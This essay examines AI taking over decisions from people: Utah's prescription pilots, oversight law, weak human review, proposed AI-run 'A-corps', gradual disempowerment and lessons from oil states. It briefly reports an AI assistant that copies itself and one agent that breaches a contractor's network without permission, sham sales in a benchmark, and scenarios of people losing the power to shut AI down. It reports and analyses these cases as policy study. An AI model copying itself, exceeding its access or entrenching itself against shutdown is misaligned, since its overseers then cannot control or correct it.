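Doctronic's prescription-renewal pilot in Utah began in January 2026. Its AI can't renew opioids, stimulants or injectable drugs, and it passes uncertain cases to a doctor, according to ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor*. Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, when KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that the company expected to move to full automation soon. The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. In March, 11 of its members asked the state to halt it. They argued that a patient's condition can change between renewals, which can make some of the drugs, such as blood thinners, dangerous. Utah kept the programme but removed two drugs from the list of those the AI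 can renew.

The three newer pilots date from October 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) lists the medical, pharmacy and telehealth laws that the state agreed not to enforce. Nolla's pilot goes furthest because it starts treatment instead of continuing treatment a doctor began. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), every prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it. Nolla consulted the licensing board first, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews.

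Regulators can't learn much about rare mistakes from the early checks. If Nolla's AI made no errors with its first 100 patients, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. If Doctronic's made none in 250 decisions, its rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. The later spot checks are weaker still. If five of 1,000 prescriptions from Nolla's system are harmful, a doctor who reads a random 10% has about a 41% chance of seeing at least one of them, and by then the patient already has the drug. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose side effects are mostly redness or peeling, but it would be a poor way to supervise blood thinners.

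### Ministers and decisions about individuals

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant on the government's online services portal, as a minister for public procurement. He said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders, to make them free of corruption. Under Albania's constitution, only someone eligible for parliament can be a minister, and the presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for Diella's creation and functioning. Diella therefore holds no legal office, and a person is responsible for what it does. The government gave no details of human oversight at the time. Keeping tenders clean also depends on the people who build and run the system. In December 2025 the head of the state agency that developed Diella was under house arrest in an investigation into rigged tenders.

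Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a decision about a loan, a benefit or a job application can. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

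The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which a bank could have avoided by having a clerk approve every credit score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of that gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This is one of the few rules that depend on who has real authority. Britain, which inherited the GDPR, loosened its version in 2025 but defines an automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so a mere signature is not enough there either.

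Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims, to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where at least two people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

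A right to human review preserves fewer jobs than a rule that people must decide. Suppose a ministry decides 100,000 benefit claims a year, and a caseworker can handle ten a day, 220 days a year. Without AI, the ministry needs about 45 caseworkers. If AI decides every claim and 3% of claimants ask for human review, two reviewers are enough.

### Whether reviewers overrule the system

How much these rules protect people depends on what the person in the office does when the system is wrong. Some well-documented cases are discouraging. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Researchers reported that clerks lacked time and feared having to justify a change to their superiors. In the United States, ProPublica found in 2023 that doctors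 at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests flagged by software over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process helped it pay doctors faster for routine claims.

A low rate of overruling could also mean that the system was usually right. A 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues avoids this problem because the researchers planted the errors. They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they missed many errors that they would probably have caught alone.

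Other people resist automated advice. Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score when deciding on bail in 2011, and Megan Stevenson found that the effect on releases faded as judges returned to their old habits. The judges may have ignored sound advice along with bad. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, give the best reason for optimism. A fault made their screening tool display some wrong scores, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the tool in those cases. The staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own view.

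The Polish clerks and the Pennsylvania staff both had formal authority to disagree, but the Pennsylvania staff came closer to real authority because they also had other information and time to use it. Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022 and concluded that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them. He proposed that agencies should have to show that oversight works before they rely on it. A test with planted errors, like Dratsch's, would be a cheap way to check whether oversight by Garfield's lawyers or Utah's doctors works.

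Boards of directors might do better than clerks. They make fewer decisions, can spend days on a merger, and can hire outside advisers. But if AI also runs the company, most of what they know about it comes from the system they are supposed to supervise. Directors could end up leaving most of their work to AI, as they do in the scenario *Looking back from 2041*. Delaware's rule would not prevent this as long as they stayed informed and acted in good faith.

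### Companies owned by people and run by AI

If signatures prove little, the law could stop requiring them and make the AI-run company itself answerable. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI would run.

It can be hard to identify which AI agent is responsible for an act. In one example, a householder lets an AI assistant improve her internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies, and one of them connects her to a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

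An A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A register would list its human owners. An AI manager would hold a secure digital key and could issue limited passes to other agents, for example letting one view network settings and another spend up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check the pass before dealing with the agent. Any action taken with a valid pass would count as the A-corp's own, so the A-corp couldn't escape liability by arguing that a subordinate agent had exceeded its instructions.

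Arbel and colleagues expect this to deter harm even when the owner isn't watching. Whatever goals the managing AI has, it needs money to buy compute, and paying damages would leave it with less. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, leaving those that control their agents well. This depends on AI managers planning far enough ahead for a possible fine to affect their decisions. In CoffeeBench, a one-sentence warning of an audit stopped the sham sales, which is slight evidence that they do, but the agents may have been following an instruction.

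Owners would normally lose only what they had put in. If an A-corp with $50,000 caused $400,000 of harm, its victims could recover at most $50,000 unless a court held the owner personally responsible or insurance covered the rest. A firm that doesn't pay for all the harm it causes has too little reason to check its work. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would persuade people to register their agents, but would reconsider it if it proved too lenient. They expect voluntary registration to fail eventually, so they would require agents that make significant deals to carry A-corp credentials, and would penalise businesses that don't check them.

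One objection to A-corps is that these AI-run companies would accumulate a growing share of wealth and so speed up the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. Arbel and colleagues respond that without A-corps, the gains from automation may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments can see, tax and redistribute a registered A-corp's assets, perhaps to people who lose their jobs. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only if it has a good record.

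The reply is convincing about money but less so about control. Registration, digital passes and audit trails would work in a company with a human board, so the benefits of identifying agents don't depend on removing the directors. Arbel and colleagues also suggest that an owner might reward a successful AI manager by letting it spend some of the company's assets on its own goals, which would move wealth out of human use. Their political safeguards rely on governments continuing to respond to voters, which is the point in dispute.

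### Who can change the rules

Delaware's legislature could allow AI directors by amending one sentence, and companies registered there could use the change wherever they do business. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise companies that govern themselves partly through software, and Arbel and colleagues see this as a precedent for A-corps. A state that acted first could attract registration fees, while the harm from a badly run company might fall on people elsewhere. LoPucki's concern about competition between states therefore applies to AI directors as well as to memberless companies. Owners and AI suppliers would gain most, but the executives and directors who control a corporation's lobbying would have little reason to press for a law that makes their own posts unnecessary.

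Britain could move in the other direction without a new Act, by bringing its 2015 ban on corporate directors into force.

Professional licences are easier to loosen than the rules on company directors. Unlike directors, doctors face a well-funded industry that wants to end their legal monopoly, and patients who would pay less without it. Utah's officials have loosened licensing rules through agreements with individual companies, and Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Adam Meier, its health policy director, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' fears for their incomes. Doctors do have a financial interest in keeping the rules, but the companies have one in loosening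 them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz hopes that AI will let each doctor manage thousands more patients than today. Patients could save a lot, since Nolla's app costs about $5 a month plus the medicine, while a dermatologist's visit costs $150 to $300.

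## Why people might lose their hold on institutions that do not employ them

The rules that reserve posts for people last only as long as legislators want them, and legislators have to win elections. People who lost their jobs to AI would still have a vote, and some would have savings and shares. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they would lose influence anyway, because much of people's hold over governments and companies comes from being needed.

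### Choosing and being needed

Kulveit and colleagues write that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees it. People achieve this partly through deliberate acts such as voting and buying, which their paper calls explicit alignment. The rest is implicit alignment, in which institutions serve people because they need people's work, taxes and compliance. A minister who cares nothing for road builders still has to pay them enough to stay healthy and turn up. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state or an economy without it.

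If AI builds the roads, a minister no longer needs to look after builders to get roads built. People also lose influence as shoppers and voters. Shoppers without wages have less to spend. Voters can still help to change the government, but the new ministers may rely on AI to tell them what the law says and to draft any changes to it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end state in which people keep their voting rights and formal authority after real power has moved elsewhere, without anyone having intended it.

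AI could also worsen existing faults in institutions. A gambling company profits from customers who can't stop, and some of its staff may be too ashamed to pursue them. An AI system with a revenue target might instead seek out more of these customers.

Losses in one area can cause losses in the others. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for looser laws, which make them richer, while AI-written news and entertainment can make the change seem normal. Remedies can also make people depend more on the influence they still have. If people lose their wages and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, households can shop again, but their spending depends on the government, so they have much more to lose if it stops responding to them.

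The same links could also help people, since voters who control the government can use it to repair the economy. Something therefore has to start the decline, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that it is AI replacing human work and thinking.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but remain well off and may even grow richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they lose the means to meet basic needs.

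| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI-run firms trade mostly with one another. People live well, but their spending directs little of what firms make. | AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and materials until people can't afford necessities. |
| Culture | People enjoy what AI makes but have little effect on which ideas spread. | AI-made content exploits human weaknesses, and harmful habits and beliefs spread. |
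| State | The government provides safety and good services, but citizens can't change its course. | The government treats people as a cost or a threat and uses AI to control them. |

In Restrepo's model, wages hold up while labour's share of income disappears. This outcome fits the relative column for the economy, but moves towards the absolute column if land or energy runs short.

Some people would accept relative disempowerment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects to the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an AI that shared their aims might handle hard problems much better, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. Drago and Laine reply that material comfort does not end greed or rivalry between states, so people should worry about any arrangement in which they have no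 power. Their reply is strongest where people can't regain control, unlike a patient who gives a surgeon control for one operation and can choose another surgeon next time.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. The "intelligence curse" is the loss of the first reason. Once AI brings in that money, spending on people no longer earns a return.

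Their corporate example is Silicon Valley, where technology companies have given programmers stock options, free meals and laundry service. The laundry service did little for revenue, but it could keep a programmer from leaving for a competitor. A company that rents compute instead of employing programmers has no such reason to offer these benefits.

Schooling is the best example for governments. As an illustration, suppose a pupil's later schooling costs $100,000 and raises her lifetime earnings by $400,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the treasury gets back $120,000, so the schooling pays for itself. If AI lowers the value of what she learns and her earnings rise by only $200,000, the treasury gets back $60,000 and loses $40,000. The schooling is then a form of welfare and has to compete with other welfare for money. Drago and Laine use this argument to answer the claim that parents will always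 want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but the government would have less reason to pay for the school.

Schooling that paid for itself before AI would stop doing so only if wages fell, and in the two-task economy that illustrated Restrepo's model, wages stay at their pre-AI level. But if the government taxed all income at 30%, then with 10,000 units of compute it would collect 1,515, of which only 15 would come from wages, so a general strike would cost the treasury about 1% of its revenue. People in that economy could therefore lose most of their bargaining power even though educating them still made economic sense.

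Drago and Laine named the "intelligence curse" after the "resource curse" that affects many rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than taxes on their people's work. The record of these states is mixed, but Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its wells, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could do both jobs, and it won't run out.

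They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A large rise in that share while income tax shrank would be a sign that the curse had begun.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts this reasoning and concludes that governments should tax AI early, before they lose their incentive to care for citizens. Companies measure and sell AI's output in tokens, which are small chunks of text, so the tax would rise with use. An early law would provide money for people who lose their jobs. But the more money the tax raised, the more the government would depend on AI revenue, as a rentier state depends on oil. The money would reach people only as long as later governments chose to spend it on them.

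### Soldiers, taxpayers and voters

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly for evidence that people have gained rights because rulers needed them. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly argued that European rulers built their states largely by preparing for war. While rulers could hire mercenaries, they had little reason to consult ordinary people. Mass armies later required conscription and much higher taxes. People resisted both, so rulers had to bargain and over time conceded representation, legal rights and public services. Governments also benefited from schools, which produced abler soldiers and workers.

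Britain in 1918 fits this account well. After a war that had conscripted millions of men, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30, which more than doubled the electorate. The same Act barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years.

A state's need for its people seems to better explain why it invests in their health and skills than why it lets them vote. The Soviet Union needed soldiers and factory workers as much as any state, and it educated them, but it never let them choose their government. India adopted universal suffrage in 1950, when fewer than one Indian in five could read and few paid income tax.

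Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, gives technology a similar role. Industrialisation made mass politics easier by moving people into towns, changing their jobs and raising their living standards, and new weapons have repeatedly shifted power between states and citizens. Drago and Laine give an ancient example. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could fight with it, which concentrated power. When iron later armed whole infantries, power spread and economic inequality fell.

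Some writers fear that cheap autonomous drones will let a government defeat any uprising. The history they cite suggests that a cheap weapon could just as well arm the public, as iron did. Much would depend on whether anyone could run the software, or only those with access to large amounts of compute.

### An institution that nobody can switch off

People can also become so dependent on an institution that they cannot withdraw from it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to turn an AI system off and still be unable to do so because it has no workable alternative.

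The benefits ministry that went from 45 caseworkers to two reviewers shows how this happens. Without AI, those two could decide only 4,400 of its 100,000 claims a year. Suppose the minister learns that the system wrongly refuses 5% of claims, which harms 5,000 people a year. She can lawfully switch it off immediately, but if hiring and training new caseworkers takes a year, more than 95,000 people will wait for a decision. She will probably leave the system running, and that may be the right choice.

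Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, rehearsals of the switch to them, and staff who keep their expertise. If the ministry kept 15 more caseworkers and let them decide ordinary claims without AI, it could still handle about 37,000 claims a year, enough for the most urgent third. Their salaries would look like waste in any year when nothing went wrong, so a finance ministry would be tempted to cut them.

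GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, assumes that researchers have solved the hard technical problem of building AI systems that shut down when asked and never try to prevent it. Even then, people could permanently lose control. The cost of a shutdown might become too high for anyone to order one, and those who profit from the system might lobby to entrench it. Competition could also make the power to shut AI down useless, because a company that switched off its AI would lose customers to companies that never did. All of them might be better off if they stopped together, but each would do best if only the others stopped. GideonF doesn't count the loss as permanent as long as people could still coordinate a shutdown.

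The researcher David Manheim commented on the post that people never had as much control as such arguments imply. In a liberal democracy, even a large majority can't reliably force a company to close a particular data centre, because the law protects the company. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replied that he leans towards seeing disempowerment as a continuation of older trends, but that another co-author, David Duvenaud, would stress that things change once people become redundant. The benefits ministry example supports Duvenaud's view, because voters can elect legislators to change a law that protects a data centre, but they can't elect 43 trained caseworkers into existence by Monday.

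### Resistance and backlash

In most of these accounts, people lose their influence with little resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls this implausible. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, and in a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, every feedback makes the danger worse while people watch their own decline. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but according to Jedlička they assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it.

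Jedlička expects conflict because new technology has often led to it. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Unions have already bargained and gone on strike over AI, most visibly Hollywood's screenwriters in 2023. Professionals who lose their jobs to AI may organise better than the Luddites did. Whom the public blames for layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused them. Jedlička imagines two hostile blocs, one of people whose living depends on AI and one of people it has displaced.

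He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, because countries differ. The European Union has strong protections for workers, which may soften the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrain AI companies directly. But the Chinese example shows only that AI might spread at different speeds, because the party's tight control over AI companies does not give citizens more influence over those companies.

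A backlash could come before superhuman AI does. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people expect superhuman AI strongly enough to redirect its development. If enough people believe that AI is about to make them powerless, they may stop its development and so prevent the outcome they expected.

The historical cases give his argument mixed support. The British government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites and made breaking the machines punishable by death, but the machines still spread. The Swing Riots achieved more, though not what the rioters intended. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The 1832 Reform Act extended the vote, but only to better-off men.

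Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest suddenly broke out. Timing is the main weakness in his case. The screenwriters could win limits on AI through their strike because studios still needed their scripts, and AI might remove that need. A riot can be effective even if nobody needs the rioters' work, but only if the state can't easily suppress it.

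Drago and Laine accept that the threat of revolt has pushed some autocrats into building welfare states. They don't rely on that threat, because the ruler's incentives stay the same, he can return to repression later, and AI surveillance would help him spot threats early. These objections apply mainly to autocracies, since people in a democracy who are angry about AI can vote.

### Whether the vote depends on being needed

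Arbel and colleagues, who count on voters to keep AI-run companies in check, see inequality as a familiar problem with known remedies, such as tax credits or a basic income. Taxing AI-run companies might do less economic damage than taxing people, because people may work less when taxes rise, while an AI has no obvious wish for leisure. Voters could also require AI developers to train their systems in different ways, so that the economy does not fill up with agents that share the same goals.

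The strongest counterargument is that politicians need votes to keep office whether or not the voters have jobs. Most of India's first electorate had little income to tax when they gained the vote. Drago and Laine's account also allows for this, because the intelligence curse removes only one of the two reasons they give for looking after people.

Garfinkel (2021) argues in *Is democracy a fad?* that democracy has become common only in the past few centuries, that industrialisation may have helped it spread, and that automation could reverse this by making labour less valuable. Elites would then have less to gain from accepting democracy and more to lose, because people without valuable work would demand more radical redistribution. For example, the rich might tolerate an electorate that wants a 40% tax on profits but not one that wants 80%.

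Rulers who wanted to stay in power against the voters' wishes would have to abolish elections or ignore the results, and who staffs the state matters most when they try. An election removes a president because civil servants, police officers and soldiers stop obeying him once he has lost, and he cannot stay unless many of them cooperate. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the forces it had assembled did not stop them. The marchers had no free vote, but the government depended on people who might refuse to shoot. If AI systems did the policing, the outcome would depend on whom those systems obeyed.

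Excluding people from public bodies is more dangerous to voters than excluding them from companies. A country could still hold meaningful elections with almost nobody working in its banks and insurers, if people counted the votes, commanded the army and staffed the courts. It might lose that protection if it automated its security forces first, even while most of its people still had jobs.

Property is a weaker safeguard than it looks. People could live on shares, and might invest well with AI's help. But a worker who loses her savings can earn a living again, whereas someone who lives on dividends and can't find work has no income if the state takes her shares or stops protecting them. She depends on the government more than a wage earner does. People may also have little control over what they own in name. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the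 King doesn't decide what it collects or how Parliament spends it. English kings resisted losing that power, which supports Jedlička, but Charles I lost even though he had an army.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't respond to these problems as they appeared. They probably could at first. Voters who still had jobs, unions and a human police force could tax AI companies, keep fallback staff and reserve some posts for people. The longer they waited, the fewer of those advantages they would have. If they also lost the vote, they could not strike to win it back without jobs, and the police might have no human officers who could refuse orders.

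## What is known about people and states that live without wages

Drago and Laine predict that governments will neglect people whose work they no longer need. No country gets most of its income from AI yet, but several get most of theirs from oil, and many people already live without wages because they have retired, lost a job or depend on a spouse. These cases can help test the prediction, because some of these people do well and others do very badly.

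### Oil and democracy

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross tested whether countries that rely more on oil exports are less democratic. He scored 113 countries from 0 to 10 on democracy between 1971 and 1997, and compared each score with the country's oil exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. He controlled for income, religion, past score and OECD membership. He estimated that a state as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower because of its oil.

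Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. Ross pointed out that farming employs more people and gives the state less revenue that is easy to collect, which fits the idea that governments listen to people they need. Oil's effect also depended on a country's wealth. In his model, $10 billion a year of new oil exports lowered the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. These figures suggest that a windfall does less harm to democracy in a rich country.

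Ross mostly compared different countries, and Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, instead compared each country with its own past, using records going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they grew richer in oil.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of those two centuries contain almost no information about oil. Foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies about as often as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies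 at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

If that is right, oil began to protect dictators only when the state collected the money. AI profits that stay with private companies might therefore affect politics differently from AI profits that fund the government. But researchers who repeated the test disagree about whether the result after 1980 holds up. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021) argues that it comes overwhelmingly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Some of these are tiny states that might not have survived as separate countries without oil, so the data leave out similar places that had no oil and did not survive. When Smith and Waldner corrected for this, they no longer found a resource curse. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democracies, and oil may have helped some new democracies last.

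*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) pooled the published results and found an overall negative link between oil and democracy that varied considerably by region and institutions. The best-supported claim is narrower than Ross's original one. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) reports no consensus that a curse exists, but substantial evidence that large oil revenues help authoritarian rulers stay in power.

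Guyana is a recent test of whether oil also harms democracies. ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015, and oil now provides more than 37% of government revenue. In 2020 the governing party lost an election and took five months to concede. Swenson and Schmoll (2026) interviewed politicians, diplomats and other experts for *Ballots over Barrels*, and they blame the delay on winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided country, a problem much older than the oil. The oil evidence is mildly reassuring about AI for people who already live in a stable democracy.

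### Norway, the Gulf and Venezuela

Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil. It invests the income in a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, according to Drago and Laine. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties, gave Norway 99 in its 2026 report. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil, and most adults there still work and pay tax. Its government has managed the windfall well, but it has never had to decide how to treat people whose work and taxes it doesn't need.

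Saudi Arabia got about 55% of its revenue from oil in 2025, according to DataSaudi. In *Freedom House*, the human rights group SANAD summarizes the 2026 Freedom House report, which gives the country 9 out of 100, including 1 of 40 possible points for political rights. The summary lists oil-funded public spending among the ways the authorities keep control.

Citizens of the Gulf monarchies are often much better off than accounts of the resource curse suggest. The United Nations commission for Western Asia (ESCWA) estimated that one in seven Saudi citizens and one in ten Omanis lived in poverty in 2021, as did fewer than 2% of citizens in Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (*3.3 million GCC nationals live in poverty*, 2023). *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that live on oil and states that most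 of their citizens "live in abject poverty", which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

Income surveys also show that most Saudis and Omanis are not poor. The Saudi General Authority for Statistics' *Household Income and Consumption Expenditure Survey Publication 2023* gives a median income for Saudi citizens of 2,896 riyals (about $770) a month per person, including children. Oman Observer's *Omani families' average income reaches RO1,839 in 2025* (2026) gives the average Omani household's income as about $4,800 a month. One in seven Saudi citizens is poor, which is a lot for such a rich country, and the median doesn't measure how much the royal family keeps.

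The claim that rulers neglect people they don't need fits Venezuela much better. The economy shrank by about three-quarters between 2013 and 2021, nearly eight million people left, and a university survey in 2021 classed about three-quarters of the population as extremely poor. Nicolás Maduro claimed victory in the 2024 presidential election, although the opposition published tallies from most polling stations showing that it had won. HeraldNet's *It's a free country — for 21 percent of the world* (2026) notes that he has since lost power. But Venezuela was also a democracy for four decades from 1958, arguably helped by its oil money. Mismanagement, lower oil prices and American sanctions explain much of the collapse, so it is poor evidence for the claim.

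Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a cleaner comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths before the age of five fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers pay for welfare when they fear revolt. Sultan Qaboos came to power during a rebellion in southern Oman, so he had a reason to win people over even though he never had to win an election.

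### People without paid work

Individuals who live without wages also differ widely. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of unemployed people, retired people, lottery winners, financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states. Although all four researchers work at Google DeepMind, which builds the kind of technology that might put people out of work, their conclusions are not especially comforting.

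Losing a job unwillingly does lasting harm. When workplaces closed in Denmark, the death rate among workers who lost their jobs was 79% higher that year, and it was still 11% higher 20 years later. Danish unemployment benefits are generous, so lost income is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, though their daily mood is about as good, partly because they have more free time.

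Retired people don't work either, and more than 90% of those in large American surveys are satisfied with their lives. The 20% to 30% who felt forced to retire do worse, and their experience looks more like unemployment. Chan and colleagues conclude that choice matters more than whether someone has a job. Similarly, in studies of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted to work were the worst adjusted, behind even those who had a job but would rather have been at home.

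How much unemployment hurts also depends on what other people expect. In a German study, unemployed people became more satisfied when they reached retirement age and were no longer expected to have a job, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. British researchers found that unemployment hurts less when a partner or many people in the same region are also out of work. This part of the harm might therefore fade if AI excluded nearly everybody. But evidence on young workers in exposed jobs suggests that AI might exclude only some people for now, and they would probably suffer much as unemployed people do today.

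Most people would also miss work itself. In several studies of American and Swedish lottery winners, between 85% and 89% kept working, including in one study where the average prize was worth $7.2 million. Some substitutes for work help. Older people who volunteer for even an hour or two a week tend to be healthier and more satisfied, though healthier people may also be more likely to volunteer.

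Dependence can cause trouble even when the money is good. Women with their own income find it easier to leave unhappy marriages, but those in happy marriages don't divorce more often. When couples divorce after 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%. Chan and colleagues see a similar risk in the Gulf. In 2001 most governments there employed more than 60% of working citizens, usually with good pay and light duties, and public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private-sector employees. When oil prices fell in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies on necessities and often answered protests with repression. A citizen could have been content for decades and still had no way to object when the terms changed.

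### Alaska's dividend and the cash trials

Alaska has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The money comes from the earnings of the Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties under a constitutional amendment that voters approved in 1976. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found that the dividend did not reduce the share of people in work, although the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. The payment is usually between $1,000 and $2,000, far too little to live on.

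Alaska is more useful as a test of whether such payments last. When oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend, and each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto because the constitution protects the fund's capital but leaves the payments to the legislature. Walker's successor won the 2018 election after promising to restore the full dividend. Legislators have mostly refused to pay it because they now use the fund's earnings for public services too. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000.

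Trials of larger payments have found modest effects on work. Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Those who got the larger payments worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others, and the share with a job was two percentage points lower. They had less stress and better mental health in the first year, but these gains faded. In Kenya, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues studied villages where a charity gave every adult about 75 cents a day. People there didn't work less overall, though many left wage labour to run small businesses.

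These trials address the worry that people will stop working if they are given money, whereas the worry about AI is that people who can't find work will stop getting money. A charity or research group chose to pay the recipients, who could still look for jobs, so the trials can't show how a government would treat people it didn't need.

### Pensioners

Retired people are a better test, because the state supports them for decades without expecting them to work again. They also vote at high rates. In the 2020 American presidential election, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24.

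In Britain, governments have promised since 2011 to raise the state pension each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5%, and they have broken the promise only once. Between 2016 and 2020 they froze most benefits for people of working age. Unemployed people could also vote, but there were fewer of them than pensioners, they were less likely to vote, and many other voters thought they should be working. Most people expect to draw a pension one day, so even young workers have a reason to defend it.

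Votes can't always protect pensions. Greek governments cut them repeatedly after 2010, although pensioners were a large share of the electorate, because the country could no longer borrow without accepting its creditors' terms.

### Which groups do well

The table compares seven groups by where their income comes from, who owns the source, whether they can vote out the government, and whether the institution that supports or employs them needs them.

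| People | Main source of income | Owner of the source | Effective vote | Needed? | How they fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegians | Wages, with services partly paid for by oil | State, for the public | Yes | Yes | High incomes and full rights |
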